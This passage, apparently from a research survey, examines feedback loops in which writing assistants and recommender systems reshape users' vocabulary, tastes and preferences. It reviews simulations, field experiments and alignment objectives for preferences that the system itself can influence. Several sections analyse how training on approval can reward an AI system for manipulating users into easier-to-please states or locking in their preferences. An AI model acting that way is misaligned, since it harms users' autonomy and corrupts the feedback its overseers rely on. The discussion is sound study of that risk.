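where *m* is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With one user, the product of the weights must exceed 1, so at least one side has to trust the other more than itself. A personal assistant is safer by this standard, but a very trusting user could still lock in a false belief with no one else in the loop.

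### Copied text or changed habits

When an abstract contains "delve", ChatGPT may have written the sentence, or the author may have picked up the word from it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for changes in vocabulary in speech, which people can't paste from a chatbot. They analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes, screened for unscripted talk, and found that words ChatGPT favors abruptly became more common after its release. They compared this rise with an estimate of how common the words would have been without ChatGPT.

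They also ran an experiment with 496 people. After a brief conversation with a chatbot, participants adopted some of its words, and the effect persisted after an unrelated task. Together, the two results are good evidence that assistants can change people's own vocabulary. They don't show how long a person keeps a new word, or whether sentence length and tone change in the same way.

Liu's reanalysis followed the same Reddit authors over time, comparing each author's comments with those of the rest of their group before and after ChatGPT's release. Authors became very slightly less typical in three of the four groups, with no clear change in the fourth. The comparison mainly captured meaning rather than style. Also, 60% of the comments had at most 47 words, so few people would have needed an assistant to write them, and Liu didn't know which authors used an assistant.

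Studies of how assistants affect writing need to allow for ordinary changes in a person's style. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) modeled each writer's style from their first 50 texts on Reddit, Wikipedia or a mailing-list archive. Within 24 months, the models became much worse at recognizing the same writers, especially on Reddit and the mailing lists. The writers' later texts were still consistent with each other and about as complex as before, so their styles had changed without becoming more generic.

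## Feedback loops in recommender systems

A recommender system, or recommender, ranks items such as videos or products for each user. Developers regularly retrain it on users' choices, including choices it influenced, which creates a feedback loop. This loop is much easier to study than one involving a public archive of writing, because a video or shopping platform can record both what it offered each user and what the user chose.

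The size of this influence varies. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) cites reports that recommendations produced 70% of YouTube's views in 2018 and 80% of the hours people streamed on Netflix in 2016. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a news service where only 11% of clicks matched an article on that day's recommendation list. Such a log consists mostly of choices people made by some other route, much like a mailbox where most of the text is still written without an assistant's help.

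### A simulated platform with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a recommender learns from clicks without allowing for its own influence on them. A user's tastes affect both what the recommender offers and what the user picks from the offer, so a click alone doesn't reveal how much of the choice was the user's. Their platform has 100 users and gains ten new items in each of 100 rounds. It works as follows:

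1. Each user has a true utility *V* for each item, which is the value they would get from it. It depends mainly on how well the item's attributes match the user's preferences, and it never changes.
2. Before choosing, the user knows only a part of this value, *P*, which averages 98% of *V*. The recommender knows neither number.
3. The recommender ranks the items for each user, and the program mixes new items into the list.
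4. The user picks the item with the highest value of *P* × *n*^(−0.8), where *n* is the item's position in the list. Nobody picks the same item twice.
5. The recommender adds the pick to its data and, in one version of the simulation, retrains before the next round.

Under this rule, the user picks the second item over the first only if its known utility is more than 1.7 times as high, and the tenth over the first only if it is more than 6.3 times as high. These users know almost exactly what they like, so most of their poor choices come from the ranking.

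Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that had access to every *V*. To measure homogenization, they paired each user with the user most similar to them according to the recommender. They calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both people had picked divided by the number that at least one had picked. If two people have each picked ten items and share four, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. Some overlap is desirable between people with similar tastes, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had with the ideal recommender.

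When a recommender was trained only once, the overlap between paired users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With retraining in every round, overlap kept growing for all four kinds of recommender, without a corresponding gain in utility. Users whose choices had become most like their partner's also tended to get less utility, relative to the ideal platform. Pairing users at random gave a similar result. Ranking items by popularity homogenized users most, and matching item attributes to each user's profile homogenized them least.

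Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt the simulation from the published description, ran it 400 times for each recommender and found the same overall pattern, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. It is still unclear how much of the effect comes from retraining, because the recommender that retrained and the one that trained once also started with different data. The one that retrained started with ten rounds of choices made without its influence, and the one that trained once started with 50. The recommender that trained once also never recommended items that arrived later, which may be why its effect faded.

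Tastes are fixed throughout, so people come to behave more alike without any change in what they want, as in Castro and colleagues' model of a shared AI.

### Whether recommendations narrow what one person buys

Newer simulations start from real purchase histories, and their results for individual users seem to conflict. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulates two years of shopping, with the recommender retrained monthly. An adoption rate sets how often a shopper takes an item from the recommender's top 20 instead of choosing independently.

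They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one item. At the end of the two years, the average coefficient for individual shoppers was 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with none, depending on the recommender, so individuals' purchases were more evenly spread on average. For most recommenders, however, purchases across the whole platform became more concentrated. Both can happen if people add variety to their own baskets by buying the same few popular products.

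Whether shoppers became more alike, however, depended on the recommender. The average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by 110% with LightGCN, which mostly recommended the 20 most popular items, and fell by up to 33% with NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the test.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, February 2026), by largely the same team, reports that individual diversity falls over time. The team simulated Amazon shoppers and users of the music service Last.fm, and tracked diversity monthly at each adoption rate. The individual Gini coefficient, which rises as diversity falls, rose at every rate in both settings.

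The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. The invented figures below show how.

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini at the start | Individual Gini after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Comparing the two rates after two years suggests that recommendations broaden what people buy, but purchases in both groups become less even over time. To isolate the recommender's effect on this trend, researchers would have to subtract the change that happens without it. Barlacchi and colleagues included an adoption rate of zero, and the individual coefficient rose similarly at every rate. The simulation therefore gives little reason to blame the recommender for the decline in evenness. Even shoppers who ignore it choose mostly from bestsellers and their own past favorites, which is enough to reinforce old habits.

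The measure covers only items a person has already bought, so someone who buys two products can score as more diverse than someone who buys ten. A person who buys coffee ten times and tea ten times has a coefficient of 0, while a person who buys coffee 11 times and nine other products once each has a coefficient of 0.45. On Last.fm, one recommender lowered the coefficient mainly by spreading people's listening more evenly over music they already knew.

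The coefficient can also rise as purchases accumulate, even if habits stay the same. For example, suppose half of a shopper's purchases are coffee and a tenth are each of five other products, including tea. After one coffee and one tea, the coefficient is 0. After ten purchases in the usual proportions, it is 0.33. A study that measured how evenly an assistant's users used their vocabulary in an ever-growing mailbox could likewise mistake the effect of accumulation for a change in habits.

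### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

Simulations can't show how a real platform responds when it suddenly receives data it wouldn't normally collect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines such a case on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

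The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the reminders' ranking scores for these users until one appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues analyzed 100,000 users each from the campaign and control groups. From April 29 to May 6, 18.5% of the campaign sample and 2.3% of the control sample received a reminder.

| Outcome | Change in the campaign week | Change afterward |
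|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Still +3.6% in the eighth week |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | About +1% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Watching live streams | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These averages include the many people in the campaign group who never saw a reminder. Among people who saw one because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an amount equal to 93% of the average for all users. These people were already on the app at night, so their own late-night use probably rose by less than 93%.

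Luo and colleagues think the campaign corrected the recommender's inaccurate estimate of its users' preferences. In their model, the recommender estimates a user's taste for celebrity content as *m*, and the true value is θ. New evidence moves the estimate to (1 − ω)*m* + ωθ, where ω is higher when the evidence is more informative. Updating has a cost, so the platform changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves far enough.

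For example, suppose *m* is 0.2, θ is 0.6 and the smallest change that triggers an update is 0.1. If ordinary viewing gives ω = 0.2, the estimate would move only to 0.28, which is too small a change to trigger an update, so the platform would keep showing few celebrity videos and learning little about them. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.4 and the feed changes. Similarly, an assistant that never drafts short refusals could keep learning little about whether its user wants them.

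The feeds changed, and the change lasted after the campaign. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games videos in the campaign group's recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Among 38 categories, those that had appeared most often alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained the most.

The share of recommendations going to celebrity entertainment itself, about 2% at the start, grew by only 0.6% in relative terms. For someone who receives 400 videos a day, that is about one extra celebrity video every three weeks, averaged over the whole campaign group. If the recommender had mainly detected a neglected taste for celebrities, this share would probably have grown more.

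Luo and colleagues considered several other explanations. If the reminders had worked only because they were persuasive or novel, the effect should have faded soon after they stopped. If they had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, users should have become more willing to watch related videos in particular, but users played a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. Live-stream viewing didn't change, though it should have increased if users had become more attached to the platform as a whole.

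A further test gives weaker support. The model predicts the largest correction for users whose interest in celebrities the recommender had only partly recognized. Celebrity recommendations increased most among users who had previously received a moderate amount of them, by 1.1% and 1.7% in two groups, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

Changed sleeping habits could also explain part of the result. People who stayed up later that week may have kept doing so, and because the recommender takes the time of day into account, their feeds may have shifted toward what it usually shows at night. Luo and colleagues could not observe the recommender's estimates directly. The experiment is strong evidence that a brief change in what people see can have effects for weeks, but weaker evidence about why. It also measured viewing rather than well-being, so better predictions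 of what people watch at 3 a.m. may not have made them better off.

### Tastes that follow recommendations

The sleep experiment's model assumes that the user's true taste stays put while the recommender's estimate moves. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, let the taste move as well. They represent a user's taste as an arrow *p* of length 1, and each item as another such arrow, *q*. The user's rating of the item is the inner product *p*·*q*, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After the user sees the item, their taste becomes

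*p*′ = *p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*

rescaled to length 1. The number η sets how impressionable the user is. A positive rating pulls the taste toward the item, and a negative one pushes it away.

If the recommender shows the same item over and over, the rating *a* after *t* showings follows from the first rating *a*₀:

1/*a*² − 1 = (1/*a*₀² − 1)/(1 + η)^(2*t*)

With η = 0.1, a user who first rates an item at only 0.1 will rate it at about 0.70 after 24 showings and above 0.99 after 50. An item that suited the user from the start would end up with almost the same rating. The recommender can therefore earn high ratings with little information about the user, by finding something they mildly like and showing it repeatedly. By the same logic, a user's growing satisfaction with an assistant's drafts would be poor evidence that the assistant had learned their style.

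In this model, users can become more alike even when recommendations are personalized. If there are fewer items than users and each user always gets the item closest to their taste, the tastes of users who share a closest item converge on it. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse". Groups that converge on different items can remain far apart.

Always showing the item closest to a user's taste also moves the user away from their original taste, unless the item matches it perfectly. Showing a random mix of items can avoid this. If a user's taste lies halfway between two items, 30 degrees from each, showing both equally often pulls the taste toward both and keeps it near the middle. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable mix exists when the catalog is varied enough. For the taste to settle, users must also become less impressionable over time. The recommender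 needs to know the original taste to choose the mix.

Real users may resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their preferences. Under some conditions, the recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions directly. A person might similarly protect their writing style by writing some emails without an assistant.

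### Recovering a taste from the choices it shaped

A recommender that treats a user's changing taste as fixed can misestimate both the original taste and the current one. In Dean and Morgenstern's model with η = 0.1, suppose a user first rates an item at 0.30 and then sees it nine more times. The ten ratings average 0.44, which is too high for the user's original taste and too low for the current one, which has reached 0.63.

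A user's original taste can sometimes be recovered in principle. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a series of ratings can distinguish it from nearby alternatives if the items shown vary in every relevant direction. They also assume that the recommender knows exactly how tastes respond to each item and that the ratings contain no noise. They leave a method for noisy ratings to future work. Even if both assumptions hold, showing the same item repeatedly can't reveal the whole taste, because the ratings show only how the user feels about that item.

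More data does not show which of two features a user likes if the features always vary together. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) argues that what consumers can learn about their own preferences likewise depends on which goods or features they have experienced together. If an assistant's long drafts always open warmly and its short ones never do, neither the assistant nor the user can tell from the accepted drafts whether the user likes length or warmth.

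A change in what people are shown can also produce the same click data as a change in what they like. If someone clicks on more celebrity videos each month, the recommender may be showing more of them, the person may have come to like them more, or both. In the sleep experiment, people became more likely to play what they received, which could be because the recommendations improved or because the viewers became more receptive. To separate the two, researchers could show randomly chosen items to people with different recommendation histories and compare what they pick. For writing, the closest equivalent is asking people to write without the assistant.

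### Where the comparison with a writing assistant breaks down

A recommender has to infer from a click that the viewer likes that kind of video, and the video itself is someone else's work. When a user accepts an assistant's draft, however, the draft enters the Sent folder as the user's own words.

Feedback loops are harder to correct when there is no record of what the system offered. A platform might show one video 100 times and get 20 clicks, and show another ten times and get four. The raw clicks favor the first video five to one, but users clicked on the second twice as often when they saw it. The platform can correct for this because it knows how often it showed each video. A mailbox with 20 long refusals and four short ones has no record of how often the assistant offered each kind. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to log what they recommend alongside what users do, and a similar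 log of an assistant's drafts would also be useful.

Recommenders and assistants also differ in where new material comes from. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, ten new items arrived every round regardless of what the recommender did. An assistant writes its own drafts, so anything new has to come from changes to its base model, randomness in its output, or the user. Recommenders are more like assistants when creators adapt their work to what the platform rewards, and Lucherini and colleagues added this adaptation to their version of the simulation.

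Personalized assistants also have advantages over recommenders. A writer can show an assistant exactly what was wrong with a sentence by replacing it, while a viewer can only watch or skip a video. Many recommenders also make people more alike by learning from everyone's choices at once. An assistant that learns only from its own user avoids this, although a shared base model still tends to make users more alike.

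## Which preferences should count when the assistant has changed them

Suppose a user wrote blunt emails, such as two-line refusals to suppliers, before getting an assistant. After a year of accepting the assistant's drafts, the user now prefers polished emails. If the assistant writes polished emails, it follows the user's current preference but misrepresents how they wrote before they had it.

Distortion is judged only against the user's present preferences, so this assistant's picture of the user isn't distorted. A profile could even be accurate about the user both before and after the change, with an entry such as "preferred blunt emails until March". The user might still object that they never agreed to change. A more accurate profile wouldn't resolve that objection, because it is about how the preference arose, and the assistant would still have to choose a style for the next email.

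As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, personalized assistants usually default to satisfying the preferences they currently infer, as if preferences were fixed. If a user now prefers polished emails, the assistant will aim to write polished emails, whatever caused the preference to change.

### Preferences that a system can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a mathematical framework for such cases by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts in steps. A Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

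In the extended version, the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects their judgments, including tastes, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same person can therefore score the same draft differently at different times, and the framework does not specify which score should count.

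A developer who assumes that preferences are fixed simply adds up the scores a user gives over time. The total rises when the drafts improve, but also when the user becomes easier to please. Training reinforces whatever raises the total, so it can reward a system for changing the user even if nobody intended that.

This argument applies most directly to assistants trained to maximize approval over time. An assistant trained only to imitate the user's sent emails isn't trained to raise future approval, although its drafts can still change the user's preferences.

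### Three objectives for one user

Two tastes and three actions are enough to describe the email case. The invented scores below show how much the user values a month of each kind of help.

| User's taste | No drafts | Blunt drafts | Polished drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Polished | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The user starts with the blunt taste. After six months of polished drafts, it changes permanently to the polished one. If *R*(*a*, θ) is the score of action *a* under taste θ, three of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are:

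- Initial preferences: the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ, θ₀), which scores every month by the taste the user started with.
- Present preferences: the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ, θₜ), which scores each month by the user's taste in that month.
- Final preferences: the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ, θ_end), which scores every month by the taste the user ends up with.

| Objective | Blunt drafts, 1 year | Polished drafts, 1 year | Blunt drafts, 3 years | Polished drafts, 3 years |
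|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | **96** | 24 | **288** | 72 |
| Present preferences | **96** | 72 | 288 | **312** |
| Final preferences | 96 | **120** | 288 | **360** |

An assistant that writes blunt drafts scores better by the user's initial preferences, while one that writes polished drafts scores better by the user's final preferences. If each month is scored by the preferences the user has at the time, the better choice depends on how far ahead the developer looks. Polished drafts score 6 points a month lower than blunt ones for the first six months and 2 points a month higher after that, so their total is higher after two years.

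Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for systems with two preference states and a one-way change between them. If the average present score after the change is higher than the best average without it, every policy that is optimal over a long enough period causes the change. In the example, those averages are 10 and 8.

The comparison assumes that a 10 from the changed user means more than an 8 from the original one, but the changed user may just score everything higher. In another of the paper's examples, a person in one state gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and in the other gives inaction 25 and influence 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, yet the present-preference objective recommends influence because it keeps the person in the state with the higher scores.

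Using initial preferences avoids this problem but makes the result depend on when those preferences are measured. If the user installs a new assistant today, their current taste for polished emails counts as their initial preference. If they later want to be blunt again, the new assistant would still aim for polished emails. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that periodically relearning the user's preferences may not end it, because a locked-in user may sincerely ask for more of the same.

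### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each. The last column applies them to the email case, assuming that the user's taste would have stayed blunt without an assistant.

| Preferences that count | Weakness | Drafts in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Can reward changing users so that they give higher scores | Blunt for periods under two years, polished for longer ones |
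| Final | Ignores earlier objections, so leaves the most room for influence | Polished |
| Initial | Locks in old preferences, and can still push people away from them | Blunt |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still reward unwanted influence | Blunt |
| Present, with no influence on preferences allowed | Blocks welcome changes and often leaves only inaction | Blunt |
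| Present, one step at a time | Can reward quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable | Blunt |
| One state chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move the user away from it | Depends on the choice |
| All reachable states, compared with inaction | Often leaves only inaction | Blunt, or up to half polished |

An objective can push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him in that life.

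Limiting an assistant to planning one step at a time can also fail as a safeguard when a developer retrains it. Suppose an assistant offers whichever draft it predicts will lead to the highest total score from the user over the next three years. Some users happen to get polished drafts early and later give high scores, so after retraining the assistant offers polished drafts more often. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate and conditions stay stable, repeated retraining of this kind leads to the same policy as deliberate long-term planning.

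The objective in the last row, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction by the standards of every preference state the user could reach. The policy must also be Pareto efficient among those that meet this requirement, meaning that none of the others is better by one standard without being worse by another. If a share *x* of months has polished drafts, the average score under the blunt taste is 8 − 6*x*. This is at least the 5 points for no drafts as long as *x* is at most one half. Under the polished taste, such a mix always scores above no drafts.

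*Constructive Alignment* criticizes ParetoUD for being so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. That happens in several of the paper's own examples, but not here, because the user prefers blunt drafts to no drafts under either taste. ParetoUD also doesn't rule out changing the user's taste, since an assistant that writes polished drafts in half the months of a year reaches the six months needed to change it.

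### The same scores with different causes

Four of the eight objectives keep the assistant writing blunt drafts over any period. That seems right if the user came to like polished emails only because the assistant kept offering them, but wrong if the user learned that suppliers found the blunt ones insulting and was glad to improve. The scores could be the same in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues give two examples of a system changing what a person wants. In one, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist who then wants more conspiracy content. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise, and once she has more energy she wants more nudges. Many people would object to the first and welcome the second, but both have the same mathematical structure, so a formula that uses only the scores has to treat them alike. More information about the person could separate them,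 but the developer would first have to decide which facts make a change acceptable.

### Looking behind preferences

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences can't be the final standard because people construct them from reasons and values. A preference only ranks options, while the reasons behind it help predict what someone will want in new situations. For example, a user who likes polished emails because they keep suppliers friendly may still want to be blunt with close colleagues, while a user who simply enjoys a warmer tone may want it everywhere.

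An assistant could try to follow informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew more or had thought longer. Tan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they learned something. But when a value itself changes, the new preference may be no better informed than the old one.

They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It would avoid assuming too much about the user's preferences, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and let the user's values grow without manipulating or restricting them. It might ask the email user what the refusal needs to achieve and explain how each version is likely to come across.

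This gives the user more control, but the assistant still chooses which version to show first, and that could influence the user's taste over many emails. Tan and colleagues allow values to change through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection, choice or even drift. They leave it to the people affected to agree on what is acceptable, so a developer can't yet use this standard to judge whether a year of gradual polishing went too far.

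### Limits on how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that assistants will influence people and proposes five constraints on how they do so.

The inner coherence constraint limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Suppose a user would choose polished drafts 80% of the time if they followed their wish for convenience, but 20% of the time if they followed their image of themselves as plain-spoken. An assistant could meet the constraint by changing the user more thoroughly, so that their self-image also led them to choose polished drafts 80% of the time.

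Reflective endorsement requires that the person, judging by their final preferences, not regret what happened. The email user meets this requirement because they now like polished emails. This criterion has the same weakness as using final preferences, since the process being evaluated also produced the preferences used to evaluate it.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people judge afterward that it made them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could itself produce that judgment, and proposes requiring people's approval both before and after the nudge. The change in the email user's preferences would pass Pettigrew's test only if the user had also been willing to make it while they still preferred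 blunt emails.

Bounded influence compares the user's preferences with a baseline, such as how they would have developed without the assistant. Suppose the user would have chosen polished drafts 20% of the time, and the assistant raises this to 80% in 12 equal monthly steps. The monthly gaps from the baseline are 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.60, which add up to 3.9. If the whole change had happened in the first month, they would add up to 7.2. A limit of 5 on the total would allow the gradual change but not the sudden one.

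But if the user's taste then stays the same for another year, that year still adds 7.2 and exceeds the budget. The paper also sets a limit meant to control the speed of change, but its formula limits the gap from the baseline at each moment. If that limit were 0.6, both the gradual and the sudden change would pass.

Epistemic integrity means that the system must not worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences. It would rule out persuading the user with the false claim that suppliers ignore short emails, but not changing the user's preferences through habit, which may involve no false belief.

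Under the empowerment approach, a system that is unsure what a person wants tries to keep that person's options open. Here, the assistant could keep offering blunt drafts and avoid making the user depend on it for every refusal.

These constraints address different ways a change can go wrong, but *Constructive Alignment* leaves others to choose the measures, tolerance levels and baseline. It also acknowledges that development without AI is a poor baseline if the person was already on a harmful path.

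### Detecting a change and finding its cause

An assistant first has to establish that the user's preferences have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Depending on the comparison, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

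Email preferences may be more or less stable than these moral judgments, but an assistant could use the same method. If a user with a fixed taste chooses the blunt draft 90% of the time, two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time. If their taste changes so that they choose it 30% of the time, answers from before and after the change will differ 66% of the time. Asking the same question twice in one week would show how much of the difference is ordinary inconsistency.

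In the kidney study, some people seemed to simplify their decisions by considering fewer factors, while others changed in ways that looked random. Keswani and colleagues conclude that methods based only on choices are poorly suited to showing why preferences changed.

An assistant would have to look for more specific evidence. The table gives examples for four possible causes, which can also occur together.

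| Cause | How it could change the email user | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Suppliers cooperate more after polite refusals | The preference is strongest for suppliers and weakens if the user finds out that tone made no difference |
| Habit | The polished draft always appears first | The user tends to pick whichever draft comes first, even in random order |
| Imitation | The user picks up the assistant's phrases | The phrases appear in emails the user writes alone, although colleagues don't use them |
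| Pressure | The assistant labels short emails "possibly rude" | The user stays blunt in private notes and returns to blunt emails when the labels stop |

Users can most easily endorse a changed preference on reflection when the change came from learning, because they can give a reason for it and check whether that reason is true. There is also a good case for counting the new preferences of a user who asked the assistant to make them more diplomatic, and a dated record of the request would be evidence that they wanted the change.

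A user may get used to the change without ever having approved of it. *Constructive Alignment* summarizes evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Accepting polished drafts could therefore help create a preference that the assistant then treats as one the user already had.

People also often learn to write by imitating writers they admire. The email user could decide whether to keep the new phrases after seeing where they came from. Someone who needs to keep a client might endorse sending polished emails but not the change in their taste, because they still wish they could be blunt. Tan and colleagues warn more generally that preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

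To find out what the user endorses, the assistant could show them an old email and a recent one, explain how its suggestions may have contributed to the difference, and ask which style they want from now on. The wording of the question can affect the answer, so the assistant should vary it. The assistant would also need records made during the year, because the user's current choices wouldn't show how the preference began. A user who first accepted polished drafts out of habit may now choose them regardless of the order in which the options are shown, and have good reasons for doing so.

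## Tests of ways to keep the user's own signal in the training data

While a user is writing an email, the assistant can identify who wrote each word because it inserts its drafts and receives the user's keystrokes. The most direct remedy is to keep that information after the user sends the email.

### Recording who typed what

A developer who records the source of each word can fine-tune a personal model only on the user's words. The assistant's words stay in the training text as context, but errors in predicting them are left out of the training objective, so training on them doesn't make the model more likely to produce them. An assistant that uses retrieval could likewise give the model only passages the user typed.

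The closest evidence from co-written text comes from Padmakumar and He's keystroke logs. The words people typed themselves kept their variety, but Padmakumar and He didn't train a model on those words.

Training on the assistant's side of a conversation record can make a model worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a chatbot's replies from about 14,000 real conversations. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed competitor's, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. The replies came from older models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. AlpacaEval doesn't measure personal style, but the result shows that replies in a user's history aren't necessarily good training material.

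Training only on typed words also has drawbacks. A deletion leaves no words to train on, so the model would learn nothing from the project manager's decision to remove an opening pleasantry. If the manager mostly writes to close colleagues when working without the assistant, the model will also learn little about how the manager addresses suppliers. When a user writes a message and then asks the assistant to polish it, the record should keep the earlier version, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that models change a lot of the text even when told to make minimal edits. That record would include sentences the user decided not to send, so it would be more sensitive than the mailbox.

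### Keeping a dated set of unaided text

Emails the user wrote before having an assistant can serve as reference data in every retraining round. In the models of selection, such data kept early drafts from determining the outcome. But the emails become outdated as the user changes.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, measured such changes in the paper abstracts of 100 researchers and the reviews of 100 Amazon customers, dividing each person's history into five consecutive periods. Between the first and last periods, the use of function words changed by 2.8 times the ordinary variation within one person's writing for the researchers, and by 4.3 times for the reviewers.

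They also compared training each person's adapter on only the current period's text with training it on all the text up to that point. Their measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a generated text shares with the real one. In the last period, the adapters for researchers scored 0.318 with current text and 0.282 with the whole history, compared with 0.298 for a model without personalization. The adapters for reviewers scored 0.307 with current text and 0.306 with the whole history.

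Old text may therefore do harm in some settings but not in others. The age of the text could explain the researchers' result, but so could the number of training steps, which is much higher when training on the whole history. Each researcher had over 500 publications, so coauthors probably wrote many of the abstracts. Both adapters kept receiving new text, unlike a locked set.

Suppose a user takes a job that requires more explanation, and their unaided sentences grow from an average of 12 words to 16. If half of the training data is a locked set of old emails and the other half is recent unaided emails, the personal model's sentences will average 14 words for as long as the user stays in the job, because the locked set still reflects how they wrote in the old one.

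Replacing the locked set with a rolling set of unaided emails from the last six months would correct this within six months. It would just as readily let in 16-word sentences that the user had picked up from the assistant, because an email's date doesn't show why the user's writing changed. The developer could keep the old set for comparison and ask the user before retiring it. A rolling set also needs a steady supply of unaided emails, and someone who writes five a month provides only 30 in six months.

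### Detecting generated text afterward

Many mailboxes already contain co-written emails with no record of their source. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a remedy for the related problem of web text of unknown origin. They trained a small classifier to estimate the probability *q* that a model wrote a text. They then drew a new training set at random, giving each text a weight proportional to (1 − *q*)^*b*. A larger *b* favors human text more strongly. With *b* = 1, the method draws a text with *q* = 0.2 sixteen times as often as one with *q* = 0.95.

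Drayson and colleagues retrained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, for nine generations on a mix of Wikipedia text and the models' own output. With equal amounts of human and generated text, resampling gave GPT-2 a final perplexity 4% or 26% lower than training on everything, depending on how the model generated text. For SmolLM2, the reduction was 1.5% or 2.5%. Resampling also did better than training on the human text alone, which suggests some of the generated text was useful. In one of SmolLM2's two settings, however, the output became about 10% less similar to human writing on a standard measure.

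The classifier was right 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text and 86% on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a developer used it to filter the six-month mailbox, in which 60% of the emails are co-written, with 86% accuracy on both co-written and unaided emails. It would keep about 34 of every 40 unaided emails and 8 of every 60 co-written ones, reducing the co-written share to about 20%. If light editing let half of the co-written emails through, the share would fall only to 47%.

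Lightly edited text is a problem even when the classifier detects it. Drayson and colleagues treated every sample as either human or synthetic, and the weight applies to the whole text. If a user rewrites half of an email the assistant drafted and the classifier gives it a *q* of 0.6, the program will draw that email less often than one the user wrote unaided, but each draw will still include the assistant's half along with the user's.

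Filtering also gets harder as personal models improve, as seen with the models fine-tuned on novelists' works. Favoring text that looks clearly human could itself distort the training data by giving extra weight to a user's most unusual emails.

### Watermarks and the traces they leave

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. In one common scheme, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green", and the program makes those tokens more likely. About 25% of the tokens in ordinary text are green, and the share is higher in watermarked text.

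In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used a watermark that can be detected in about 100 tokens, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. An unchanged 120-word draft would be long enough. Each token's score depends only on that token and the two before it, so replacing one token affects at most three scores. Ten of these replacements in a 150-token draft would leave at least 120 scores intact. The watermark should therefore still be detectable after light editing, though it can't show whether the user liked the wording that remains.

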